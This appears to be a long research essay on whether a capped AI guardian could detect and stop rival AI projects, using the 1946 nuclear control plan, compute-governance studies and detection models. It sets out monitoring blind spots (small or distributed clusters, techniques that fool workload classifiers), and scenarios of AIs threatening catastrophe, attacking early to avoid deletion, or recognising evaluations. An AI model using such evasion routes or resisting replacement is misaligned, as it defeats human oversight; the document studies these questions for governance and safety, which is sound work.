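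The board first considered having nations promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors check that they kept the promise. It unanimously concluded that this could not provide security, mainly for political reasons. The mines, reactors and separation plants that serve a power industry also supply most of what a bomb needs, so inspectors would have to judge what each nation meant to do with them. Nations that distrusted one another would have strong reasons to cheat. Inspection would also take many people. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which is one type of uranium separation plant. The board doubted that suitable experts would want such dreary work.

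A machine guardian would not get bored, and its makers could run as many copies as their hardware allowed. The board's technical objection is harder to answer. It thought that an agency with only police duties would fall behind the science "within a very short period of time", and so would not know enough to recognise new dangers, new ways of evading the rules or the beginnings of a weapons programme. It concluded that the controlling agency had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone who might try to evade it.

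This standard is relative, so a capped guardian that met it on its first day would not necessarily keep meeting it.

The board gave the example of the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated U-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. They were huge and used enormous amounts of power, so an inspector in 1946 could sensibly have looked for large buildings and heavy power lines. The board thought separation plants would probably always be like this, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that this is "not a law of nature". If somebody had found a compact method, inspectors who had stopped learning could have missed the plant.

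The board therefore wanted the controlling agency to do its own research, including research on atomic explosives, which nations would be forbidden to do. Any peaceful by-products would be secondary. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that only the best-informed agency could tell where dangerous work began, and that it should be the first to know if a new material could be used in a bomb. The board expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and thought that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve anyone's confidence.

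The line between safe and dangerous activities needed clarifying within two weeks. The board's report, published on 28 March 1946, had classed some reactors as safe for nations to run because they would use denatured fuel. Denaturing adds another isotope, chemically identical to the explosive material, that makes the mixture hard to use in a bomb. On 9 April the Department of State (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had helped to write the report. The scientists explained that denaturing would in some cases only make a bomb much less effective, and that it could not provide adequate safety by itself. Writing that statement required technical knowledge that an inspector who knew only the rules would not have had.

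### Banning the operation instead of judging its purpose

The board also looked for a way to make recognition require less skill. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all the dangerous operations in the field. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists the activities that nations and their citizens would have to give up:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
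- enriching uranium in U-235
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research and development on atomic explosives

Inspectors would then no longer have to work out why somebody was mining uranium. Any mine that did not belong to the authority would itself be a violation, a "red light" that needed no further evidence. The board pointed out that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to determine whether somebody is misusing a lawful one.

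The warning would also come early. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says a workable plan should produce danger signals early enough for other nations to act. Getting from a mine to a bomb takes a long series of large and unusual projects, and the board thought nobody could hide the whole effort. Even a nation that seized the denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

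A rule of this kind can still work when its writers get some of the science wrong. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that nobody would be able to maintain fusion reactions on earth for the foreseeable future. But in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so the authority's monopoly on uranium would still have covered it.

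The rule depends on uranium being indispensable. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, it is concentrated in a limited number of places, and in 1946 it had few commercial uses. The board admitted that control would be far harder if clay or iron would do instead. It dismissed that possibility because it considered the relevant physics settled. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes "firm anchor points" in a changing field, around which people could build a system of control.

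AI research has no sign of danger as reliable as uranium. The closest equivalent is a large stock of advanced chips, but these have many ordinary uses, and no theory gives the minimum number a dangerous AI needs.

In the 1946 plan, the ban and the research supported each other. The ban meant that inspectors did not have to judge anyone's purpose, and the board let an agency that would keep learning decide what the ban should cover. The designers of a capped guardian have to choose how much to rely on bans and how much on continued learning. If the guardian keeps learning, it can keep its bans fairly narrow and adjust them as the science changes. If it does not, the bans it sets at the start have to cover the right things for as long as it operates.

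A fixed limit on the size of training runs would have to be very strict. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a limit that has to last five years must start at 1/243 of the size that is dangerous today. If they become ten times as efficient every year, it must start at 1/100,000 of that size, which would forbid a great deal of harmless work. Over the 200 years of Goertzel's nanny, even the lower rate would put the limit far below a single calculation. Algorithms can't improve that much, but nobody knows how far they will improve.

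The 1946 board was less ambitious. It wanted arrangements that had a reasonable chance of working for the next decade or two and could be changed after that. It also left nations free to use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, because it feared that a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose public support.

The plan was never tested. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and he presented it in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and considering enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan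 came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 it had no prospect of being adopted.

The negotiators also disagreed about whether the authority should have the right to do weapons research. The same dispute could arise over a guardian, because others would have to place a lot of trust in a body that does the research it forbids them to do. The plan failed because the great powers would not agree to it, so its failure is not evidence about whether the authority would have recognised new dangers.

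### What a weaker mind can know about a stronger one

The 1946 board was thinking about people trying to outwit other people. A rival that had passed parity would be more intelligent than the guardian, a problem the board did not have to consider.

When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. Writers on AI safety have named a more precise version of this difficulty after Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

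A human playing chess against Deep Blue can predict the result more easily than the moves. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities the player would assign to Deep Blue's options. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one whose merits the player missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Vingean uncertainty is the combination of being less sure what a smarter agent will do and more sure of the outcome.

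A guardian facing a smarter rival could not list all the ways the rival might evade or attack it, so it could not prepare for each of them. It could still know that the rival was dangerous, just as a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the grandmaster's moves.

The guardian might also recognise a rival from the quality of its design. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a giant alien machine. They could tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that somebody very capable had built it to move energy efficiently, even if they had no idea what the energy was for. A guardian might notice that a project was using power and chips unusually well, but it would still have to understand the parts, as the people in the example do.

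One reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person with enough time could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict its moves exactly. A guardian with plenty of hardware could similarly predict what a rival's software would do by capturing it and running it, but the guardian would then be running the system it was supposed to prevent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, presents a broader idea in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent uncontainable when others cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, although the novice can be sure that it won't knock over the board. Greater intelligence is the usual cause, but Yudkowsky adds that a less capable AI can also be unpredictable if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle. A rival much less capable than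 the guardian might surprise it in the same way, so Goertzel's reply about the chimps is too confident even while the gap is large.

Uncontainability is worse when the other agent also knows relevant facts that the observer doesn't. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* describes somebody from the tenth century thinking about how to cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Even if they happened to imagine the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

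A weaker mind can still check some answers that it could not have found. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are correct by multiplying them. A guardian could therefore require developers to prove that their projects are safe, instead of trying to work out every danger itself. That helps only with claims that are easy to check, and nobody knows an easy way to check that a new AI could not defeat the guardian. The developers of a secret project would not submit any claims. In experiments, oversight also becomes less reliable as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer.

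### Fixed intelligence with growing knowledge

Goertzel's cap limits the nanny's general intelligence but leaves it free to learn, so the 1946 argument against a police agency that falls behind the science may not apply to it. The air conditioner example partly supports this. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as the engineers who invented air conditioning, but they lacked a few years of physics lessons. The authority's staff would also have had ordinary human brains, and the board expected them to keep up by learning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommends that the authority set up laboratories without much delay.

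But the board required the authority to be as inventive as its opponents, not only as well informed. In 1946 both sides had human brains, so an authority that kept learning could hope to meet both conditions. A guardian could hope to meet them too while its rivals were less intelligent than it was. Once they were more intelligent, extra facts might not be enough. A chimp would not understand an air conditioner however long it looked at one, and *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people would be just as unable to understand some of a superintelligent machine's strategies. If rivals pulled far enough ahead, the guardian would be like the chimp in Goertzel's analogy.

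Settled science limits what even a much smarter opponent can do. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, which no amount of intelligence should make possible. A guardian could rely on similar limits to judge how much heat a data centre must give off, but much less to judge how much intelligence somebody could get out of that data centre.

The guardian would also need a source of new knowledge. The 1946 authority would have encouraged research in universities and companies, licensed their reactors and sent its engineers to advise them, and so learned what they were doing. A guardian that banned most AI research would lose this source. The discoveries that mattered most to it would be those people made in secret, so it would have to make the same discoveries itself. Physicists can study bombs without becoming more powerful, but an AI that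 studies how to make AI more capable is learning how to exceed its own cap. Its makers would have to trust it not to use what it learned.

Adding knowledge without adding intelligence may also be difficult. Current AI systems gain much of both from the same training. If the guardian learned through further training, its effective compute would rise, weakening the cap. Its makers could instead store new facts in a separate database, but the guardian would still have to understand what it looked up, which could be hard if the material relied on concepts it had never learned.

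If these difficulties can be solved, learning would delay the recognition problem considerably. A guardian that keeps learning could probably judge most projects well until its rivals nearly matched it. After that, it would have to rely more on bans that take little judgement to apply. It should set these bans early, while it still understands the research well enough to know what they should cover.

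## What would the guardian have to monitor?

A ban that takes little judgement to apply works only if the guardian can see when somebody breaks it. To build a dangerous AI, a rival project needs chips, electricity, a site, and people or machines with good ideas about how to use the hardware. Some of these are hard to hide, but a trained model or an idea can fit on a memory stick. What the guardian has to monitor depends on how much of each resource a project still needs.

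Most research on this problem concerns treaties between states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for verifying and enforcing such treaties and examined how small a project could get before each kind of control stopped working. GPUs are the chips that most developers use to train AI. The usual unit of size is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A guardian like Goertzel's could use the same methods and could also look inside buildings whose automation systems it controlled, so estimates based on satellites and public records probably understate what it could detect.

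### Chip factories and chips

Chip factories are the easiest input to watch. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. Simpler chips might become good enough as algorithms improve, but a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the guardian would lose the ability to find the data centre first.

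The guardian could therefore count new chips as they left the factory. Finding the chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden facilities with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, identified the facilities that house 15% of the total.

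Chips that reported their own location would help. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates a registry of such chips among the most effective measures. But today's chips can't report their location, and owners can't add the feature to many of them, so the registry would have gaps until those chips wear out. These counts also exclude the graphics cards in ordinary computers.

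### Power and buildings

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a guardian could look for a data centre's cooling equipment as well as its power consumption. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers outside. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a small building with one looks unusual from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the facility fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs only the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

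Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much worse below that. The evidence for this number is thin. It comes from one computer program that classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is for facilities that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites ten times as large.

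Electricity records have the same weakness. There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly what 100 H100s draw. Millions of other businesses use about as much. A test that correctly cleared 99% of innocent sites would raise about 10 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres and 10,000 among a million ordinary commercial customers. A guardian with a very large force of robots might be able to visit them all, but people would notice the visits.

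*Is a pause enforceable?*, the two researchers' summary of this work, suggests that governments could enforce a pause in AI development for as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long that might be, assuming that such a run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today (an arbitrary figure) and that the training time stays the same. The slowest rate, 1.5× a year, is what Rahman assumes for software if a treaty restricts research. The other two are the historical estimate and a rough guess for catch-up in an open market.

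| H100-equivalents needed | What is visible from outside | Years from now at 1.5× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment that looks wrong for the building | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

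### Many small sites instead of one large one

A project might not need a large building. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would forbid linking smaller clusters for a joint task. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the ban on linking would be hard to enforce, because the owner of one small site could deny being part of anything bigger.

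Rahman's paper uses a simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments, to estimate what a network of unregistered sites could train. It assumes a well-funded developer, ordinary internet connections, up to two years of training, and an authority that is actively looking for violations. In the simulations, such a network could exceed every existing or proposed legal limit on training compute, though a run of 10^25 calculations would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre.

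The extrapolation goes far beyond published runs. The largest of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 calculations, about a hundredth of what Rahman believes is feasible, and the main efficiency estimates come from much smaller experiments. The simulator also assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh training data. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 calculations.

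MIRI's remedy is to require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either high-bandwidth memory or computing power. Memory limits how large a model each site can hold. MIRI's summary in April estimated that this change would nearly double the cost of an illicit run, while the paper in May put the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 calculations. Both estimate that the developer would need about five times as many sites.

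The number of sites probably matters more than the money. People have to buy, install and repair the equipment at each site, and any of them could report the project. MIRI expected tens of thousands of sites and thought it highly unlikely that anyone could keep them secret, but this applies only to the largest runs. Rahman's estimates range from a handful of sites for the smallest prohibited run to nearly 5,000 for the largest, before the fivefold increase.

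Rahman also rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but not against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another. A worldwide guardian could reach those insiders, if they were willing to talk to it. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic very low against everyone, partly because encryption hides the content of most traffic. The most useful evidence of a network of small sites therefore comes from chip registries, purchases and staff.

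### What known chips are doing

The guardian would also need to know what registered chips were doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one approach, measuring the electric current flowing into a GPU to check that it matches the work the operator has declared. It cites an earlier study in which a classifier used readings from the chips themselves to identify hidden training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to 43% against one hiding technique that the classifier had not been trained on. In another study, a similar technique reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, and adding a second test restored it to at least 98%.

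This is encouraging for inspectors who keep doing research, because someone had to notice the gap and invent the second test. A guardian that had stopped learning would keep using the first test.

Telling training apart from other work is easier than telling forbidden research apart from permitted research. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would not correspond to such a simple distinction. An experiment with a dangerous new algorithm may use the same amount of power as one with a harmless algorithm. The 1946 plan avoided this kind of problem by banning whole activities.

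### People and ideas

Research is harder to see than large-scale training because much of it needs little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the hardware that the original researchers used. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of calculations, although some of those needed many chips for a short time.

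The hardware behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach around 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the researchers must have used more than their papers report. But a guardian shouldn't count on the trend, because people with few chips would choose experiments that needed few.

Scher regards a cluster of about eight H100s as effectively undetectable, and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. It would help a guardian that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone eventually has to test them at a scale that is easier to detect. It would also help that few people can advance the frontier. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, but the range runs from thousands, counting only technical staff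 at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers. Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would reduce the total effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research:

- eight for covert projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations
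- twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, including resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices and automated review of their code
- five for declared chips, including review of training runs and of the content that AI models produce
- three for limiting the spread of AI systems, algorithms and data that would help with research

Seventeen of the 28 methods apply only to organisations or chips that the authorities already know about. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and conventional intelligence work to be most effective. Many of these methods collect people's testimony, notes and messages. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search can find written evidence of their work.

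One of the most useful mechanisms catches hidden research when the researchers try to use it. A small secret team might invent a better training method but need a large, monitored data centre to exploit it. Reviewers would check whether each large training run used any method that was both new and relevant to frontier AI. Even a capped guardian could keep a list of known methods and flag everything else. But unless it understood current research well enough to tell which flagged methods were harmless, it would have to forbid them all.

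Published research is easy to monitor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections. Unpublished ideas are harder to monitor. RAND, an American research organisation, counts them among the most strategically valuable assets in AI and warns that theft or leakage could save a rival years of work. Scher says an important algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, which makes it hard to secure.

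Ideas also make chip counts a poor guide to progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from two US administrations said it had surprised them. Anyone who only counted chips could also make the opposite mistake and treat a stockpile meant for ordinary cloud computing as a bid for superintelligence.

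### Copies of trained models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating that training. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the files can take up terabytes, but that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and smaller models run on consumer hardware. Once a copy escapes, monitoring factories and power stations would do little to help the guardian find it.

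The guardian might also find a copy without being able to tell how dangerous it is. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Nobody currently has a way to establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and Scher adds that models are increasingly able to recognise when somebody is testing them.

Copies that can do AI research matter most. Until such systems exist, a rival project needs both experts and computing power, and the guardian can look for either. Afterwards, the project needs only computing power. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, partly because they could house both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments.

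### The chance of finding a project in time

Suppose the guardian is equally likely to discover a project at any point in its life, at an average rate of *d* discoveries a year. A project that takes *t* years then finishes undiscovered with probability e^(−*dt*). Strictly, *t* should count only the years until the project crosses the resistance threshold, since discovery after that is too late. Nobody has measured *d* for secret AI projects, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

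If *d* is 1, the guardian takes a year on average to find a project that keeps running. A three-year project has about a 5% chance of finishing before the guardian finds it, and a six-month project has about a 61% chance. A long-lived guardian faces this risk repeatedly. If somebody starts a three-year project every year for 50 years, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

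| Length of each project | Chance that one finishes unseen (*d* = 1) | Chance that at least one of 50 does | Value of *d* that keeps the chance for all 50 below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 5% | 92% | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 37% | Almost 100% | 6.9 |
| 6 months | 61% | Almost 100% | 13.8 |

In the last row, the guardian would have to find a typical project within about four weeks of its start.

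The value of *d* also depends on how large a project is. If each site in a network has a 1% chance per year of exposing the whole network, *d* is about 1 for a network of 100 sites and about 3 for one of 300. Rahman observes that longer projects give the authorities more time to find them, but faster ones need more sites. In this simple model, doubling the sites doubles *d* and halves *t*, so the two effects cancel exactly and the risk of detection depends only on the total number of site-years.

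Better algorithms reduce that total. If it falls threefold every year, a project with a 5% chance of finishing undetected this year would have a 37% chance next year and a 72% chance the year after. The guardian's surveillance could therefore stop working within a few years even if it got no worse.

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because the guardian may miss every project that falls within a blind spot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the guardian has a blind spot that all 50 rivals use, and that otherwise it catches everyone. Each project still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 92% to 5%, and if one does succeed, all 50 do.

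Uncertainty about *d* matters too. With 50 independent three-year attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed if *d* is 0.5, but the chance is 12% if *d* is 2. The guardian's builders might not be able to tell these cases apart until it was too late, because a guardian that has found no projects may be doing very well or very badly.

The number of attempts isn't fixed either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* draws on work in cryptography about cheats who want to stay hidden, and who can be deterred by a combination of how likely they are to be caught and how much they would lose. Imperfect surveillance could therefore discourage a company with a lot to lose, but it might not discourage a state that believed the first project to get past the guardian would control the future. Both sides would also learn each time the guardian discovered a project, and a capped guardian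 might learn less than its rivals.

### When monitoring has to reach ordinary computers and conversations

A guardian would need little intelligence to count chips and read electricity meters. As long as dangerous projects need tens of thousands of chips, it could find most of them this way, even if its rivals understood AI better than it did. It would still need someone to keep lowering the number of chips that counted as dangerous.

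Once 1,000 chips are enough for a rival project, observing from outside would no longer be sufficient, and the guardian would also need a nearly complete chip registry, informants, and access to ordinary commercial buildings. Once a few chips or a home computer are enough, it would have to monitor what computers are doing. Scher suggests monitoring software for the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers, but the guardian would need something similar on every computer powerful enough for such a project. It would need this sooner if an escaped AI researcher could run on consumer hardware, however much computing power it took to train a new one.

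The guardian would probably have to monitor conversations early, even though it is the most intrusive step. The limit on chips falls because people discover better algorithms, and about half of the discoveries in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. To slow these discoveries, the guardian would have to watch the researchers, including what they write and whom they talk to, while there are still only tens of thousands of them. If it left them alone, it would later have to watch nearly everyone's computers. Once AI systems can do the research, the guardian will learn much less by listening to people.

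Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greater with a guardian because it would control the monitoring and could not easily be replaced.

Under the assumptions in the table of chip needs, the guardian could rely on monitoring data centres alone, rather than on its intelligence, for about one to four years if research continued freely. If it also limited progress to 1.5× a year, this period might last six to eleven years. In both cases, its makers would be relying on it to understand AI research long before the 200 years were up.

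## Can the guardian stop a project it has found?

The guardian's ability to stop a rival project depends on its resources and authority as well as its intelligence. A police officer can arrest somebody much cleverer than she is because she has a radio, colleagues and the right to enter the building. A guardian like Goertzel's would have far more than that. The table lists what it might control when a rival project begins, and what could make each advantage useless.

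| Advantage | What the guardian can do with it | What could make it useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Run many copies of itself to search, plan and look for flaws | The rival uses methods that none of the copies understands |
| Energy | Cut off the electricity to a site | The rival has its own generators, or copies of its AI elsewhere |
| Factories | Refuse to supply chips and build more robots than the rival can | The rival already has enough chips |
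| Robots and weapons | Occupy the site and remove the hardware | The rival can defend the site or take control of the robots |
| Legal authority | Search buildings, freeze bank accounts and demand help from companies | A state protects the project |
| First move | Act while the rival still depends on a few people and places | The guardian finds the project too late |

Some of these work against a rival of any intelligence. An AI ten times as capable as the guardian still can't run without electricity, so if all its chips are in one building, the guardian can stop it by cutting the building's power. The resistance threshold would then lie above parity, and the guardian could still stop the rival for a while after losing its lead. The guardian would be in a much weaker position once the rival had copies elsewhere, money of its own or people willing to act for it.

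The resistance threshold could also lie well below parity. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) points out that an AI might turn on its makers only to gain enough freedom of action to defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world itself. Defeating those attempts is easier than defeating the more powerful AIs outright. He also defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A rival with that advantage might not need to defend its data centre if it could credibly threaten to release an engineered disease whenever the guardian's robots approached.

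### Gaining a dominant position without self-improvement

Turchin and colleagues report Sotala's argument that even an AI that doesn't improve itself could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. It could do this if it were good at designing new weapons or at military or political planning.

They suggest that one way to get there is for a superpower already close to world domination to build the AI. The government could give the AI secret information, a lot of money and control of nuclear weapons. They think even a narrow AI that only calculated nuclear-war scenarios might show such a state how to strike with a high probability of no retaliation. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) also describes a gradual route, in which AIs make up a growing share of the economy and people have more and more reason to hand control to them.

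These arguments make it plausible that a capped guardian could gain a dominant position, but keeping it is harder. The weapons it designs in its first year are as good as its fixed intelligence allows, and a rival that overtakes it can design better ones. The guardian would do better to use its early advantage to control things that go out of date slowly, such as power stations and chip factories. Turchin and colleagues put the number of chip factories at about 200 in 2019 and thought that closing them might slow AI drastically. But they also thought that existing computers, including a large supply of graphics cards, might be enough to create an AI.

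### The time available

The guardian has to stop a project after it becomes visible and before it can resist. Let *k* be the resistance threshold divided by the detection threshold, both in effective compute, and let *a* be the rival's yearly growth factor, as before. The window between the thresholds lasts

*W* = ln *k* / ln *a*

and the guardian succeeds only if

time to detect + time to respond < *W*

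The time to detect runs from when the project becomes visible to when the guardian notices it. If *k* is 10, the guardian has about 2.1 years against a rival that grows 3× a year, and under seven months against one that grows 60× a year.

The table also uses an illustrative assumption from the discussion of monitoring that the guardian takes a year on average to notice a project it could see. The chance of stopping the project in time is then 1 − e^(−(*W* − *r*)), where *r* is the response time in years.

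| Rival's growth a year | Window when *k* = 10 | Chance of success if the response takes six months | Chance if it takes one month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 80% | 87% |
| 10× | 1 year | 39% | 60% |
| 60× | 6.7 months | 6% | 38% |

A quick response matters mainly against fast rivals. Refusing to sell chips to such a project would leave it with the chips it already has, and a court case could easily take longer than the time available to stop it. Cutting the power could take minutes if the guardian already controlled the grid. A guardian with fast rivals would therefore need control of things like power supplies in advance, and permission to use that control without asking anyone first.

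The tenfold gap would not last either. The detection threshold depends mostly on a project's physical size, but the resistance threshold depends on its capability, and better algorithms make a project of the same size more capable. If algorithms improve threefold every year, the gap disappears in about 2.1 years. After that, a new project could become unstoppable before the guardian could detect it.

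The formula also assumes smooth growth. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on sabotage between states that gives its author's own views, points out that developers can make a model considerably more capable after training, in ways they cannot fully predict. A project might cross the resistance threshold in one afternoon through a software change, without adding any hardware that the guardian could notice.

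Recursive self-improvement could shorten the window much further. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month. If ordinary research gives 3× a year, a decade in a year would cut the 2.1-year window to about 11 weeks, and a decade in a month would cut it to about six days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which they think leaves plenty of time to act. That is enough time to bomb a data centre whose location everybody knows, but it doesn't leave much for a guardian that still has to find one.

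### The case that defence is harder

A guardian is the attacker when it raids a data centre and the defender when a rival tries to break into its software, turn its robots against it or slip past its surveillance.

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider whether AI that does what its operators want could protect the world from a hostile AI capable of taking over. They give several reasons why this defence might fail. A defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. Several imperfect layers of defence can add up to a good one, but not if an attacker can win everything by winning in a single domain. In their example, an AI escapes, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again.

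They also think the law would hold the defender back. A hostile AI can hack into servers, steal money to hire people and manipulate anyone, but a defensive AI belongs to people or organisations that have to obey the law. Barten and Martin compare five legal forms it might take: a security company, a police force, an army, a secret service and a sovereign. An AI police force, for example, could act only on its own state's territory and only after somebody had broken a law.

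Goertzel's nanny is closest to the sovereign, so it would avoid most of this legal handicap. It would still face some of it, because it is inhibited from doing what a strong majority would oppose. A rival could exploit that inhibition by putting its chips in a hospital basement.

Barten and Martin also mention that an AI that expects its makers to delete or replace it has a reason to attack early, even if it will probably lose. A guardian that hunts down rival AIs would probably make this danger worse, because it gives every hidden AI the same expectation.

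A lawful defender, on the other hand, may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A guardian with a worldwide mandate would have more of these than anyone. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain, which seems right, since there are no cases to study. Seth Herd, commenting on their essay, thought the defences they describe would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can strategise at a truly superhuman level, so they would give months to years of extra time. If he is right, the defences would work for a capped guardian until its rivals were much more capable than it was.

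### How resources change the balance

Whether attack or defence is easier can depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model two kinds of conflict in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In both, growth in investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *x* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes *y*. On average, the attacker is left with *x* × (1 − *y*/*N*) flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the attacker gets 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls because the defender has found nearly all of them.

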